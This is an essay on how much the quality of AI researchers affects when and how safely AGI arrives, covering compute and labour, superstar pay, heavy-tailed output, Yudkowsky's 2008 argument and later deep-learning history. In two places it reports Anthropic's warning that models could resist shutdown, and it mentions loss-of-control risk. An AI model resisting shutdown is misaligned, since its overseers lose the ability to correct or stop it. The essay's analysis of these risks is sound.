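# How much the quality of AI researchers matters for when and how safely AGI arrives

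## What it means for researcher quality to matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build one, and people who follow their efforts disagree about how much the outcome depends on who does the research. Some think a few exceptional researchers will largely decide when AGI arrives and whether it is safe. Others think a large number of competent researchers would get much the same result, provided they had enough computing power and money.

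Definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

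The companies in question are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a lab that stops improving its models can drop out of the group as others advance. Research at these labs includes capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and alignment research, which tries to make the systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Universities and non-profit organisations also do both kinds.

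Researcher quality could affect how soon AGI arrives, but nobody knows even roughly when that will be. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, collects forecasts that are decades apart. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another. An aggregate of two prediction sites gave even odds of AGI by 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI talked of 2027 and 2028.

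Researcher quality could also affect how safely AGI arrives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, covers deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and malfunctions, which range from fabricated answers to "loss of control". Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it warned investors that models could resist shutdown and that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The second warning connects safety to speed, since a researcher who brings AGI forward by a year also leaves one year less for alignment work.

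### Researchers, compute and data

The three main inputs to AI progress are researchers, data, and computing power (compute). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that assembling enough of them to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A recruiter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the competition for AI talent, said that compute and data go to waste without the right people.

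Researchers use compute for experiments to find out which changes to a model are worth making, and labs then use it to train their finished models. Access to compute is very unequal. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to figures in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

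Adding researchers also has limits, because people who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Models of AI progress often represent this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does. The rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the effort would multiply the rate by about 1.4.

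It is unclear whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how readily one can replace the other. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. Their alternative model, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that frontier research requires, gave an estimate near zero. That would mean extra labour achieves little unless compute grows too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and proposes also asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

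### What researcher quality is, and what it is not

Researcher quality means how much a researcher adds to good research per unit of time and resources. The definition includes resources because two researchers who reach the same result are not equally good if one of them used ten times the compute.

Quality also consists of several skills. Some people are good at coordinating thousands of chips, others at engineering or at inventing algorithms. Arguments about exceptional researchers most often mention research taste, the skill of choosing which problems to work on and which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project also includes learning from the experiments. Taste is distinct from speed, since a fast engineer can still choose the wrong experiment. It matters more as experiments become more expensive. Wallstreetcn puts the compute for one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions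 of yuan or more, so a wrong direction can cost more than several researchers' salaries.

Neither test scores nor credentials measure what a person adds to research now. Intelligence, as tests measure it, probably helps with most of what makes a good researcher, but a person can score very high and still spend a decade on a question that leads nowhere. Credentials record what a university or an employer once thought of someone.

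Paper counts are also a poor measure of researcher quality because they depend on the employer. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed AI researchers as they moved from universities into companies. The study covered 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021, according to 이's South Korean newspaper report, *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. Those who left academia entirely for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year than comparable academics and produced 530% more patents. They also earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Changing employer can hardly have altered their ability enough to explain the differences in papers and patents.

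Differences in pay can greatly exaggerate differences in researcher quality. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that superstar researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times what most of their colleagues do, and perhaps over a hundred times what a postdoc earns. The essay warns against inferring a hundredfold gap in quality from this. It applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which a small edge in ability becomes a huge edge in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and quantity cannot easily make up for quality. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. An AI model with close to a billion users reaches a large enough market. Quantity cannot easily make up for quality if labs can run only so many experiments and need someone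 who knows which ones to run.

Labs pay top researchers partly for things other than ability. Many manage teams, and many know the results of expensive experiments that a rival has not run. Wallstreetcn reports that Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe", which includes the size of the model, the mix of data and the training route. A new hire who brings a recipe can be worth a great deal of money to the lab without adding anything new to the field.

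Nobody has a good direct measure to replace these. Epoch AI points to RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, as a valiant attempt. But its tasks are small and isolated, while work at a frontier lab involves millions of lines of code and a lot of coordination.

### Heavy tails

Arguments about talent often use a few terms from statistics. Someone at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the group. A standard deviation measures spread, and is roughly the typical distance from the average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. Scores follow a bell-shaped "normal" curve, so a score of 130, two standard deviations above average, is near the 98th percentile, and 145 is near the 99.9th. These scores rank people, but they don't measure how much more research someone at 145 will produce than someone at 130.

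In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few members account for a large share of the total. *My notes on searching for outliers*, a forum post that draws on an article by Ben Kuhn, gives the rule of thumb that a distribution is heavy-tailed if the top few percent are a large multiple of the median. Income meets this test, with a world median of about $2,500 a year and about $45,000 for the top 1%. Height does not, since the tallest people are only a few feet taller than average. Mathematicians define the term more strictly, and writers on talent often use it loosely. Daniel and Todd give an example of a very heavy tail in *How much does performance differ between people?*, where they point out that the top 0.5% of the companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator hold more than two thirds of the total market value.

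Ordinary differences in skill can produce a heavy tail in research output if the skills multiply. Suppose good research takes five skills and someone is 1.5 times as good as the median researcher at each. If output were the average of the five, they would produce 1.5 times the median. If it were the product, they would produce about 7.6 times the median (1.5 to the fifth power). Multiplying many independent factors tends to give a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and whose logarithm follows a bell curve. So research output can have a heavy tail even if intelligence follows a bell curve. Epoch AI mentions this multiplication of skills as another possible source of the pay gaps.

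### Five claims inside "talent matters"

People who say that talent matters for AGI may be making any of five claims:

1. Researchers differ greatly in quality.
2. The best are hard to replace.
3. Their ability makes AI safer, and not only faster.
4. Employers and funders can recognise them in advance.
5. They are scarcer than money.

It is easy to slide down this list as if each line followed from the one above. None does.

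A researcher can be much more productive than their colleagues and still be easy to replace. Replaceability depends on a person's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with them and what would have happened without them. Suppose one scientist makes ten discoveries, each of which rivals would have made a month later, while a colleague makes a single discovery that would otherwise have taken another five years. The first scientist has moved science forward by ten discovery-months and the colleague by sixty. If all the discoveries are equally valuable, the colleague has had six times the effect.

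A person can also be hard to replace without being much better than others. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar draws insights from three of them, a very good researcher draws insights from two, and hiring more very good researchers yields only the same two insights. But if the very good researchers drew different insights from one another, a few of them together would match the superstar.

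A researcher can also matter more to one lab than to the world. A month's lead may be worth billions to the lab but barely change when AGI arrives. Epoch AI compares the bidding for researchers to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to execute trades slightly sooner, with almost no social benefit.

Being irreplaceable also doesn't make a researcher good for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that building AGI safely needs exceptional people, but an exceptional person who works on capabilities may just bring AGI sooner. Even alignment work can have this effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold capabilities back, because people cannot make good use of a system they cannot control. If so, someone who solved such a problem would make AI safer but also remove an obstacle to capabilities. Whether their work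 was good overall would depend on how large each effect was.

Even if the best researchers do make AI safer, an employer has to identify them before hiring them, and most evidence of large differences in performance comes from looking back at past results. Similarly, an investor who knows that one of 200 start-ups will be worth more than the rest combined, but not which one, has a reason to back many of them. Daniel and Todd therefore ask separately how large the differences are and whether they can be predicted.

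Researchers whom everyone can recognise as good are not necessarily scarcer than money. A small safety organisation might be able to name ten people it would hire tomorrow but have salaries for only three. A frontier lab may have plenty of money but few people to hire. In *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, 이 quotes a recruiter who puts the number of people able to build and deploy a large foundation model at 1,000 worldwide, or 2,000 at most. Even so, people are not necessarily the lab's binding constraint, which is the input that would raise output most for its cost if the lab had a little more of it. A field is "talent-constrained" when that input is people. At frontier labs it could well be compute.

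Labs already act on some of these claims. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that small, talent-dense teams are best for frontier research, and Contrary Research quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass". Funders must decide whether to spend their next million on salaries, training new researchers or compute. People choosing careers want to know whether a good but unexceptional researcher can contribute much. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours told them in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) that differences in productivity can be really important, but that people often oversell them.

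## The argument that building AGI safely needs exceptional people

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that safe AGI depends on exceptional people. In 2008 he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for people and stay good while it improves itself. Most of the argument comes from three blog posts he wrote on consecutive days in September 2008: *The Level Above Mine*, *Competent Elites* and *Above-Average AI Scientists*.

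The argument is roughly that building a mind under precise control is too hard for an above-average scientist. Most people can't tell an above-average scientist from a much better one, so they don't notice the shortfall in others or themselves. AGI had a reputation as a hopeless problem, so it attracted people who didn't see how hard it was, while the best researchers worked on something else. So, on this argument, no single AGI project was much of a threat, but a community that shared its partial successes might eventually build AGI without understanding it.

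Much of the evidence is Yudkowsky's impressions of people he had met. He didn't measure their ability, and he acknowledged that they were an unrepresentative group.

### Why above average might not be enough

*Above-Average AI Scientists* begins with a man who was eager to work on Friendly AI. He told Yudkowsky that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding help. Yudkowsky thought the man had no hope of doing the work, but had trouble explaining why.

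His reason was the nature of the work. He complained that nearly everyone in AGI rushed to write code instead of first looking for a theory precise enough to permit "stable self-improvement". An AI that rewrites itself could alter its own goals by mistake, and the altered version would then do the next round of rewriting. Programmers normally find their mistakes by running a program and seeing what goes wrong, but that is a bad way to find this kind of mistake if the program is by then too capable for anyone to stop.

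Yudkowsky still held this view five years later. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with a grant-maker, he said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" decades later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have been far more concerned about safety from the beginning. On this view, a company can't build its AI with ordinary researchers and then bring in exceptional ones to make it safe.

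Starglider, a pseudonymous former research associate at the Singularity Institute, ranked the skills similarly in *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*, placing AI design a level above ordinary software design, general AI design a level above that, and the formal theory of Friendly AI higher still. Starglider also told anyone hoping to work on general AI that Yudkowsky's older page, *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, still applied. (A seed AI starts out limited and improves itself.) Starglider thought few people were qualified to work on an AGI project and considerably fewer were fit to lead one.

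The claim is narrower than it can sound. Yudkowsky was asking whether someone could build a mind from scratch on the hardware of the day, "reliably as an individual rather than by luck as one member of a mob". When a commenter accused him of deciding after a few minutes' chat that people couldn't contribute, he replied that he had said only that "they couldn't have cracked it".

Nobody has built AGI safely, so nobody knows how much ability it takes. Yudkowsky relied on an analogy instead. He wrote that someone was the best physicist in the world in ancient Greece, and asked whether that person could have visualised Newton. The analogy supports his argument less than it seems to, because the Greeks, however clever, didn't have algebra or Galileo's experiments with falling bodies. Yudkowsky joked in the same essay that Newton only had to invent "first-year undergraduate stuff", and students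 of ordinary ability do now learn in a year what it took Newton to discover. So exceptional ability may be essential for finding a theory but much less important for using it, and accumulated knowledge can put a discovery within reach of people who couldn't have made it earlier.

The premise remains plausible if safe AGI needs a new theory that one person, or a few, must hold in mind all at once. It is much weaker if the problem divides into parts that different people can solve and check.

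Exceptional people might also fail. Yudkowsky wrote that even the best person in the world has levels of ability above them that nobody occupies. One commenter on the essay thought Yudkowsky was the dangerous one, because he believed he was smart enough to make a safe AI. Another found it reassuring that he wouldn't build anything without a formal proof of safety. The first thought Yudkowsky was more likely to convince himself he had such a proof than to actually have one.

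### Judging people above one's own level

In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky writes that the physicist E. T. Jaynes was the first author whose mathematical arguments struck him as formidable. A friend who borrowed Yudkowsky's copy of Jaynes's textbook, *Probability Theory*, compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, a creature that grows more powerful with age in fantasy novels.

He thought ability came in levels and that people struggle to tell apart the levels above their own. If everyone with a PhD seems really bright to you, you won't see much difference between a typical AGI researcher and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, or Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google.

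Yudkowsky believed he could see the difference in ability. In *Competent Elites*, he says he left a mainstream AI conference early because the ordinary researchers seemed so far below the field's big names. He ranked partners at lesser-known venture capital firms somewhat above those researchers, and the investor Steve Jurvetson higher still. He had watched Jurvetson refute an analogy between immune systems and defences against nanotechnology by explaining how natural viruses trade off virulence against transmission. People at AGI conferences seemed to him about equal to the partners at lesser-known firms, which put them above the average mainstream researcher but below Norvig and McCarthy.

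These rankings rest on conversations, talks and what Yudkowsky called "aura". Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI Lab, impressed him at a conference in 2007, though he couldn't remember any stunning idea in the talk and hadn't spoken to Brooks for long. Yudkowsky called his sample of the elite "extremely biased", since he mostly met people who would invite someone like him. Commenters pointed out that seeming smart is a large part of a chief executive's job, and they wanted to know what these people had produced.

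Brooks is also a problem for the wider argument. Yudkowsky rated him at least as highly as Jurvetson, but thought Brooks's approach to AI, which gave robots complicated reflexes and no model of the world, was dreadful. If someone so able could be so wrong about how to build a mind, then making AGI safe would require exceptional people who were also right about AI.

The economist Robin Hanson objected on different grounds. Yudkowsky's ratings tended to agree with people's reputations, but Hanson argued that this didn't show either was accurate, because Yudkowsky might be responding to the same cues as everyone else. In the comments on *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the point had force, but replied that people can't fake mathematics in conversation and that he rated some awkward mathematicians highly. He said he wouldn't discard his judgement unless someone offered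 a better standard.

Ben Goertzel, who organised the yearly AGI conference, doubted that researchers could be ranked on a single scale of ability. He argued that nobody understood AGI well enough to know what kinds of thinking it would need, so a researcher who looked mediocre to Yudkowsky might be excellent in a way Yudkowsky couldn't recognise.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a creationist could build AGI. Yudkowsky had learned over lunch that the head of a funded corporate AGI project was a creationist. He thought nobody who rejected evolution could understand minds well enough to build one. Goertzel, an atheist, saw no reason why a creationist couldn't solve the scientific and engineering problems. Another commenter listed religious thinkers who had made major contributions to the theory of rationality. The first was Thomas Bayes, after whom Bayesian reasoning is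 named. Yudkowsky considered it a sign of promise when a researcher "spoke fluent Bayesian".

It's hard to dispute that people are poor judges of those who know much more than they do. Yudkowsky thought that people can't discriminate more than one level above their own, but this applies to him too. The premise is more useful as a warning about self-assessment. Yudkowsky admitted that when he was young, he compared himself with other people who planned to build AGI and ended up "way too impressed" with himself.

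### Who worked on AGI in 2008

Yudkowsky thought a selection effect was keeping the best researchers out of AGI, even though one might expect its importance to attract them. In his account, McCarthy had tackled the problem in the early days, when nobody knew it was difficult, and eventually realised that he couldn't solve it. By 2008, someone like Norvig knew the limits of his own abilities and could have a very successful career in mainstream AI, which left AGI to people who "fail to comprehend the difficulty".

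This could happen even if researchers judged the difficulty correctly on average. Suppose a thousand researchers estimate how long AGI will take. Their average is right, but their estimates vary widely, and only the fifty most optimistic decide to work on it. Nearly everyone in the field will then have underestimated the problem. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

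The job market also discouraged able people from working on AGI. Starglider guessed that fewer than a thousand jobs worldwide involved full-time work on general AI. Start-ups that attempted it ran out of money after about two years on average. Some university departments had publicly given up on general AI after the "AI winter", a period when AI funding collapsed, and academic careers rewarded small, publishable steps. Even an excellent researcher who judged the difficulty of AGI correctly might therefore have chosen to work on something else.

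But a selection effect describes a group, and individual members can differ a lot. Yudkowsky himself said that people at AGI conferences were visibly a level above the average attendee of a mainstream conference, and that Steve Omohundro might be on a par with Norvig.

Some people also entered the field because they thought the stakes were enormous, even though they knew the odds were bad. Starglider and Yudkowsky were two of them. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. So the selection effect was a decent reason to doubt a typical AGI project, but not to dismiss all of them.

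### The danger of the crowd

Yudkowsky didn't panic when another project promised AGI within five years. He wrote that normal AGI researchers weren't evil, ill-intentioned or dangerous as individuals. "Only the mob of them is dangerous", he wrote, because its members can learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate hacks.

He compared the mob to natural selection, which understands nothing but produced human intelligence by accumulating lucky successes. An average engineer is a far better designer than natural selection, "at least six levels" better by his reckoning. In the comments he explained that he had guessed an engineer could do in a year about what evolution does in a million years, and a million has six zeros. These aren't the levels on which he compared himself with Jaynes. He concluded that a community of engineers could also produce an intelligence, with "around the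 same degree of precise control" as evolution. Evolution had very little control over the result, since it selected for leaving more descendants but produced a species that uses contraception.

Yudkowsky thought that ordinary researchers could collectively build AGI, but that exceptional people were necessary to control it. People sometimes cite him to show that AGI itself depends on geniuses, but this part of his argument suggests the opposite. If he was right, researcher quality may matter much more for how safely AGI arrives than for whether it arrives.

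Commenters argued about how much large groups of less exceptional people could do. James Miller thought most of the benefits of innovation had come from gradual improvements. For that kind of work, he wrote, fifty people with barely enough IQ for a master's degree in chemistry were far more valuable than one person as intelligent as Yudkowsky. He expected AGI to emerge from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, without the need for a precise theory of self-improvement.

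Carl Shulman asked in reply whether it would be surprising if the best mathematicians and programmers were fifty times as productive at developing new techniques and algorithms as people barely able to attempt such work. Neither he nor Miller offered data, and a fifty-fold difference would only make one outstanding person equal to Miller's fifty.

The more useful part of the exchange was about how different people's work combines. Four geniuses with 200 passable assistants might do better than six geniuses. The claim that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants is much stronger. If assistants are useful only when somebody gives them the right things to do, the first claim could be true and the second false. Miller pointed out that passable programmers contribute in both cases. So the chemist Yudkowsky turned away might have been able to help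 if he learned to program.

Miller also proposed salaries as a test, but he wasn't sure whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times as much as its average engineer. Others thought salaries understate what the best people contribute, and one gave the example of Einstein, whose work had little commercial value in the short term. But salaries can also exaggerate differences in ability because of the superstar effect.

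Another commenter doubted that the mob's AI would be very dangerous. A system cobbled together from half-baked theories and trial and error would have about as much trouble improving itself as a person would have operating on their own brain. Progress would then stay gradual, and people would have time to notice problems, though it is less clear whether they could fix them.

### The Bitter Lesson

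The strongest objection to relying on brilliant insight came a decade later from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. In a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge, and by a large margin.

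Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. In 1997, a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and some of those researchers dismissed this as brute force. Something similar happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers had hand-designed detectors for edges and other features, until neural networks learned better detectors from data.

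Sutton thought that researchers kept making the mistake of building their own knowledge into AI systems because it helps at first and is satisfying. But then progress levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to take advantage of more compute. He recommended search and learning because they keep improving as computers do.

Yudkowsky saw the problem very differently in 2008. When he asked whether someone could build a mind from scratch on the hardware of the time, he assumed that only understanding was missing. One commenter on his essay thought that a self-improving AGI could have become irresistibly powerful even on the computers of two decades earlier. Developers have since needed far more computing power to train their leading models than any AI project had in 2008. Some brilliant design might have worked on a computer from 2008, but nobody found one.

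*The Bitter Lesson* is consistent with the view that researchers' ability matters. Somebody had to invent the general methods, bet on them before the computing power was available, and make them work. A lab that accepts Sutton's advice still needs people who can tell which method will keep improving with more compute.

His examples also all concern performance. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong, so researchers can try many things and keep what works. Control has no such simple score, because a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it is more capable or in a new situation. Compute can replace a lot of insight where success is easy to measure, but we can't infer from this that it can do the same for control. Learning methods may even make control harder, since nobody writes what the system learns and people may not understand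 it.

### What happened after 2008

*Above-Average AI Scientists* conceded that a breakthrough might repopulate the field with "Norvig-class minds". Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was that breakthrough. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin. The basic ideas behind their neural network were decades old, and they trained it on two graphics cards made for gamers.

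Few people at the AGI conferences or the Singularity Institute had bet on this. Starglider described neural networks as an area that wasn't "really that hard", where most people just messed about with parameters instead of doing anything rigorous. The hard part would be getting such methods to work for general AI. Hinton had worked on neural networks through years when most of the field considered them a dead end. He is an example of an exceptional researcher who mattered, but he contributed persistence with a general method, not the precise theory of minds that Yudkowsky was looking for.

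As far as anyone can tell, the most able people did join the field. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, both trained as physicists, co-founded Anthropic. Hinton and Demis Hassabis each shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Norvig himself co-wrote an essay in 2023 arguing that AGI had already arrived. Prizes and fame don't measure ability precisely either, but they are better evidence than an impression formed over lunch.

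Yudkowsky's prediction was about more than talent. He warned against judging how well future researchers would understand the theory of Friendly AI from how badly the researchers of 2008 did. Later researchers did take the danger more seriously. Hinton, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the frontier labs didn't wait for a theory of Friendly AI before trying to build AGI. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the next essay in Yudkowsky's series, had summed up his plan as an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI first and a powerful AGI second, and thought it risky. An obvious risk is that somebody else skips the first step, as the frontier labs did, and finishes sooner.

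Progress in the 2010s looked a lot like the pooling of successes that Yudkowsky feared, with researchers publishing what worked and others building on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation at Google in 2017. Its eight inventors combined attention, a technique earlier translation systems had used, with a technique from image recognition and a widely used training algorithm. Miller was right about the gradual route, although he had guessed a different Google service.

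Researchers often learned why a method worked only later, or never. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, tried several variations on one of its components and found that some worked better. He had no explanation, and in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* he attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Meta's Llama models and many others use one of his variants. This is almost exactly what Yudkowsky meant by accumulating hacks.

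But Shazeer is one of the most sought-after researchers in AI. Yudkowsky had associated precise understanding with exceptional people and lucky hacks with ordinary ones. In deep learning, exceptional people have often worked by trial and error too, because it was the fastest way to make progress. This weakens the idea that better researchers would automatically bring better control. Researchers also have to want control enough to accept slower progress, and their employers have to let them.

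AI research is also less of a shared effort now. Frontier labs keep many of their results secret, and few organisations can afford the largest experiments. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably come from a handful of rich companies drawing on a decade of published research, rather than from a lone genius or the research community as a whole.

The claim about control has held up better than the rest. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read those numbers and predict everything the model will do. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could resist shutdown, which suggests that it doesn't have precise control over them.

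Even so, developers have more control over their models than natural selection had over early humans, because they can look for worrying tendencies and correct them. They can test a model before release, examine parts of its inner workings, and retrain it using people's judgements of its answers. Most of the time, current models do roughly what their users ask. This is far short of what Yudkowsky thought necessary, and it's uncertain whether it will be enough for systems much more capable than their developers.

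It is also uncertain whether exceptional people could have done better. MIRI spent years looking for the kind of theory that Yudkowsky wanted, and in December 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky still attributed much of the field's lack of progress to a shortage of people who could do the necessary work. He may be right, but MIRI would probably also have failed if the theory needed another thirty years of work, or if no such theory exists.

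## How unequal research output is, and how much of that is ability

Yudkowsky judged scientists from talks and conversations. Others have counted published papers, and since the 1920s their counts have shown that a few scientists write a large share of them. It is much harder to tell how much of this comes from ability, because luck, money and reputation can produce the same pattern.

### Counting papers

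In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and of physicists listed in a German history of physics. He found that the number of people with n publications is about 1/n² of the number with one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). So for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to about 1.645, so authors with a single paper should make up 1/1.645, or 61%, of all authors, which is close to the 60% or so that Lotka observed.

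If nobody wrote more than 100 papers, Lotka's rule would imply that the 61% of authors with one paper wrote only 19% of all papers, while the roughly 5% with more than ten wrote about 44%.

Lotka's law can't hold exactly, because without an upper limit it implies an infinite average number of papers per author. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, used the chemistry data to compare the pure law with a version in which very high counts are rarer. The exponent also varies, and Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, says only that it is often nearly 2.

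Lotka's lists left out people who had published nothing. The physicist William Shockley included them in a 1957 study of the staff of government, industrial and university laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's data, where more than a third of the staff published no papers over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the total.

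### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley thought output was so unequal because a researcher has to clear several hurdles to produce a paper. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight he proposed: thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the journal's changes. Someone who fails at any one of these has no paper, so the chance of producing one is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle.

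If a researcher is 50% better than average at all eight hurdles, their output is 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 times the average. A 50% advantage at only four of them gives about five times the average. One serious weakness can cancel most of the benefit. Someone who is 50% better at seven hurdles but has a tenth of the average ability at the eighth produces only 1.7 times the average.

If the hurdles are literally probabilities, a 50% advantage at one is possible only if the average researcher fails it at least a third of the time, because nobody can have more than a 100% chance of clearing it. An average researcher with a two-thirds chance at each of the eight hurdles would finish about 4% of the papers they attempt, and the researcher who is 26 times as productive would never fail. One commenter on the blog post calculated that if the skills are independent, only about 0.4% of researchers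 are above average at all eight. The share would be higher if people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others.

Shockley later became notorious for promoting eugenics, but his arithmetic doesn't depend on whether people inherit these skills or learn them. A bigger problem is that the same person doesn't have to clear every hurdle. Someone with good ideas who writes badly can find a co-author who writes well. This could reduce inequality, but another commenter thought it might increase it, because people who are good at collaborating could put their names on many more papers.

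Some of the hurdles in Shockley's model are also specific to publishing. Persistence with journals adds to a person's list of papers, but it does little for a researcher at a frontier lab who never submits the work. It is still plausible that the other factors multiply there, since a good idea is of little use to a lab if nobody can implement it or interpret the experiment. But the lab can hire different people for each part, and the model then describes the team better than any one member.

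### Is performance heavy-tailed, or only the measure?

Output might be this unequal only for papers. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether individual performance in general follows a bell curve or a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve in the same family as Lotka's rule. They ran five studies covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes.

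The largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. For each field, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted how many articles each author had published from January 2000 to June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors. They fitted a bell curve and a Pareto curve to the counts, and the Pareto curve fitted better in all 54 fields. In agriculture, the bell curve predicted about 35 authors with ten or more articles, but there were 460.

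The other studies used measures such as Grammy nominations and terms in parliament. The Pareto curve fit better for all 42 groups of entertainers but only 31 of the 42 groups of politicians.

A bell curve fits this kind of data poorly, so a Pareto curve can easily fit it better. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve with those values would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of articles. The comparison shows that the counts are very skewed, but not that a Pareto curve describes them better than other skewed curves, such as the lognormal that Shockley's hurdles would produce.

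Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that much of the skew came from the choice of measure. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can use it to draw conclusions about how performance varies. For example, it should cover everyone who does the job, including those who do it badly, compare people in similar jobs, reflect what people do, and combine several kinds of behaviour. They gave cases from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations where measures that failed one or more of the conditions produced a highly skewed curve. Measures that came closer to meeting the conditions fitted a bell curve better.

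By these standards, the study of researchers has obvious gaps. It excluded researchers with no article in the top five journals and ignored what the others published elsewhere. It also grouped people who mostly teach with people who run large laboratories.

But the reply doesn't settle how unequal research is, because behaviour and results can have different distributions. If ten researchers choose sensible experiments and run them equally well, but only one makes a breakthrough, their results are much more unequal than their behaviour. A fair manager should look at behaviour, but when AGI arrives depends on results. Adding up scores for many kinds of behaviour also tends to produce a bell curve, since a person's high scores on some offset low scores on others.

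Chambers's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found a similar split. Managers' ratings of employees fitted a bell curve best, while objective measures fitted an exponential curve, which has a longer upper tail. Neither kind of measure is obviously more accurate. O'Boyle and Aguinis had excluded supervisors' ratings partly because employers often tell supervisors to fit their ratings to a bell curve.

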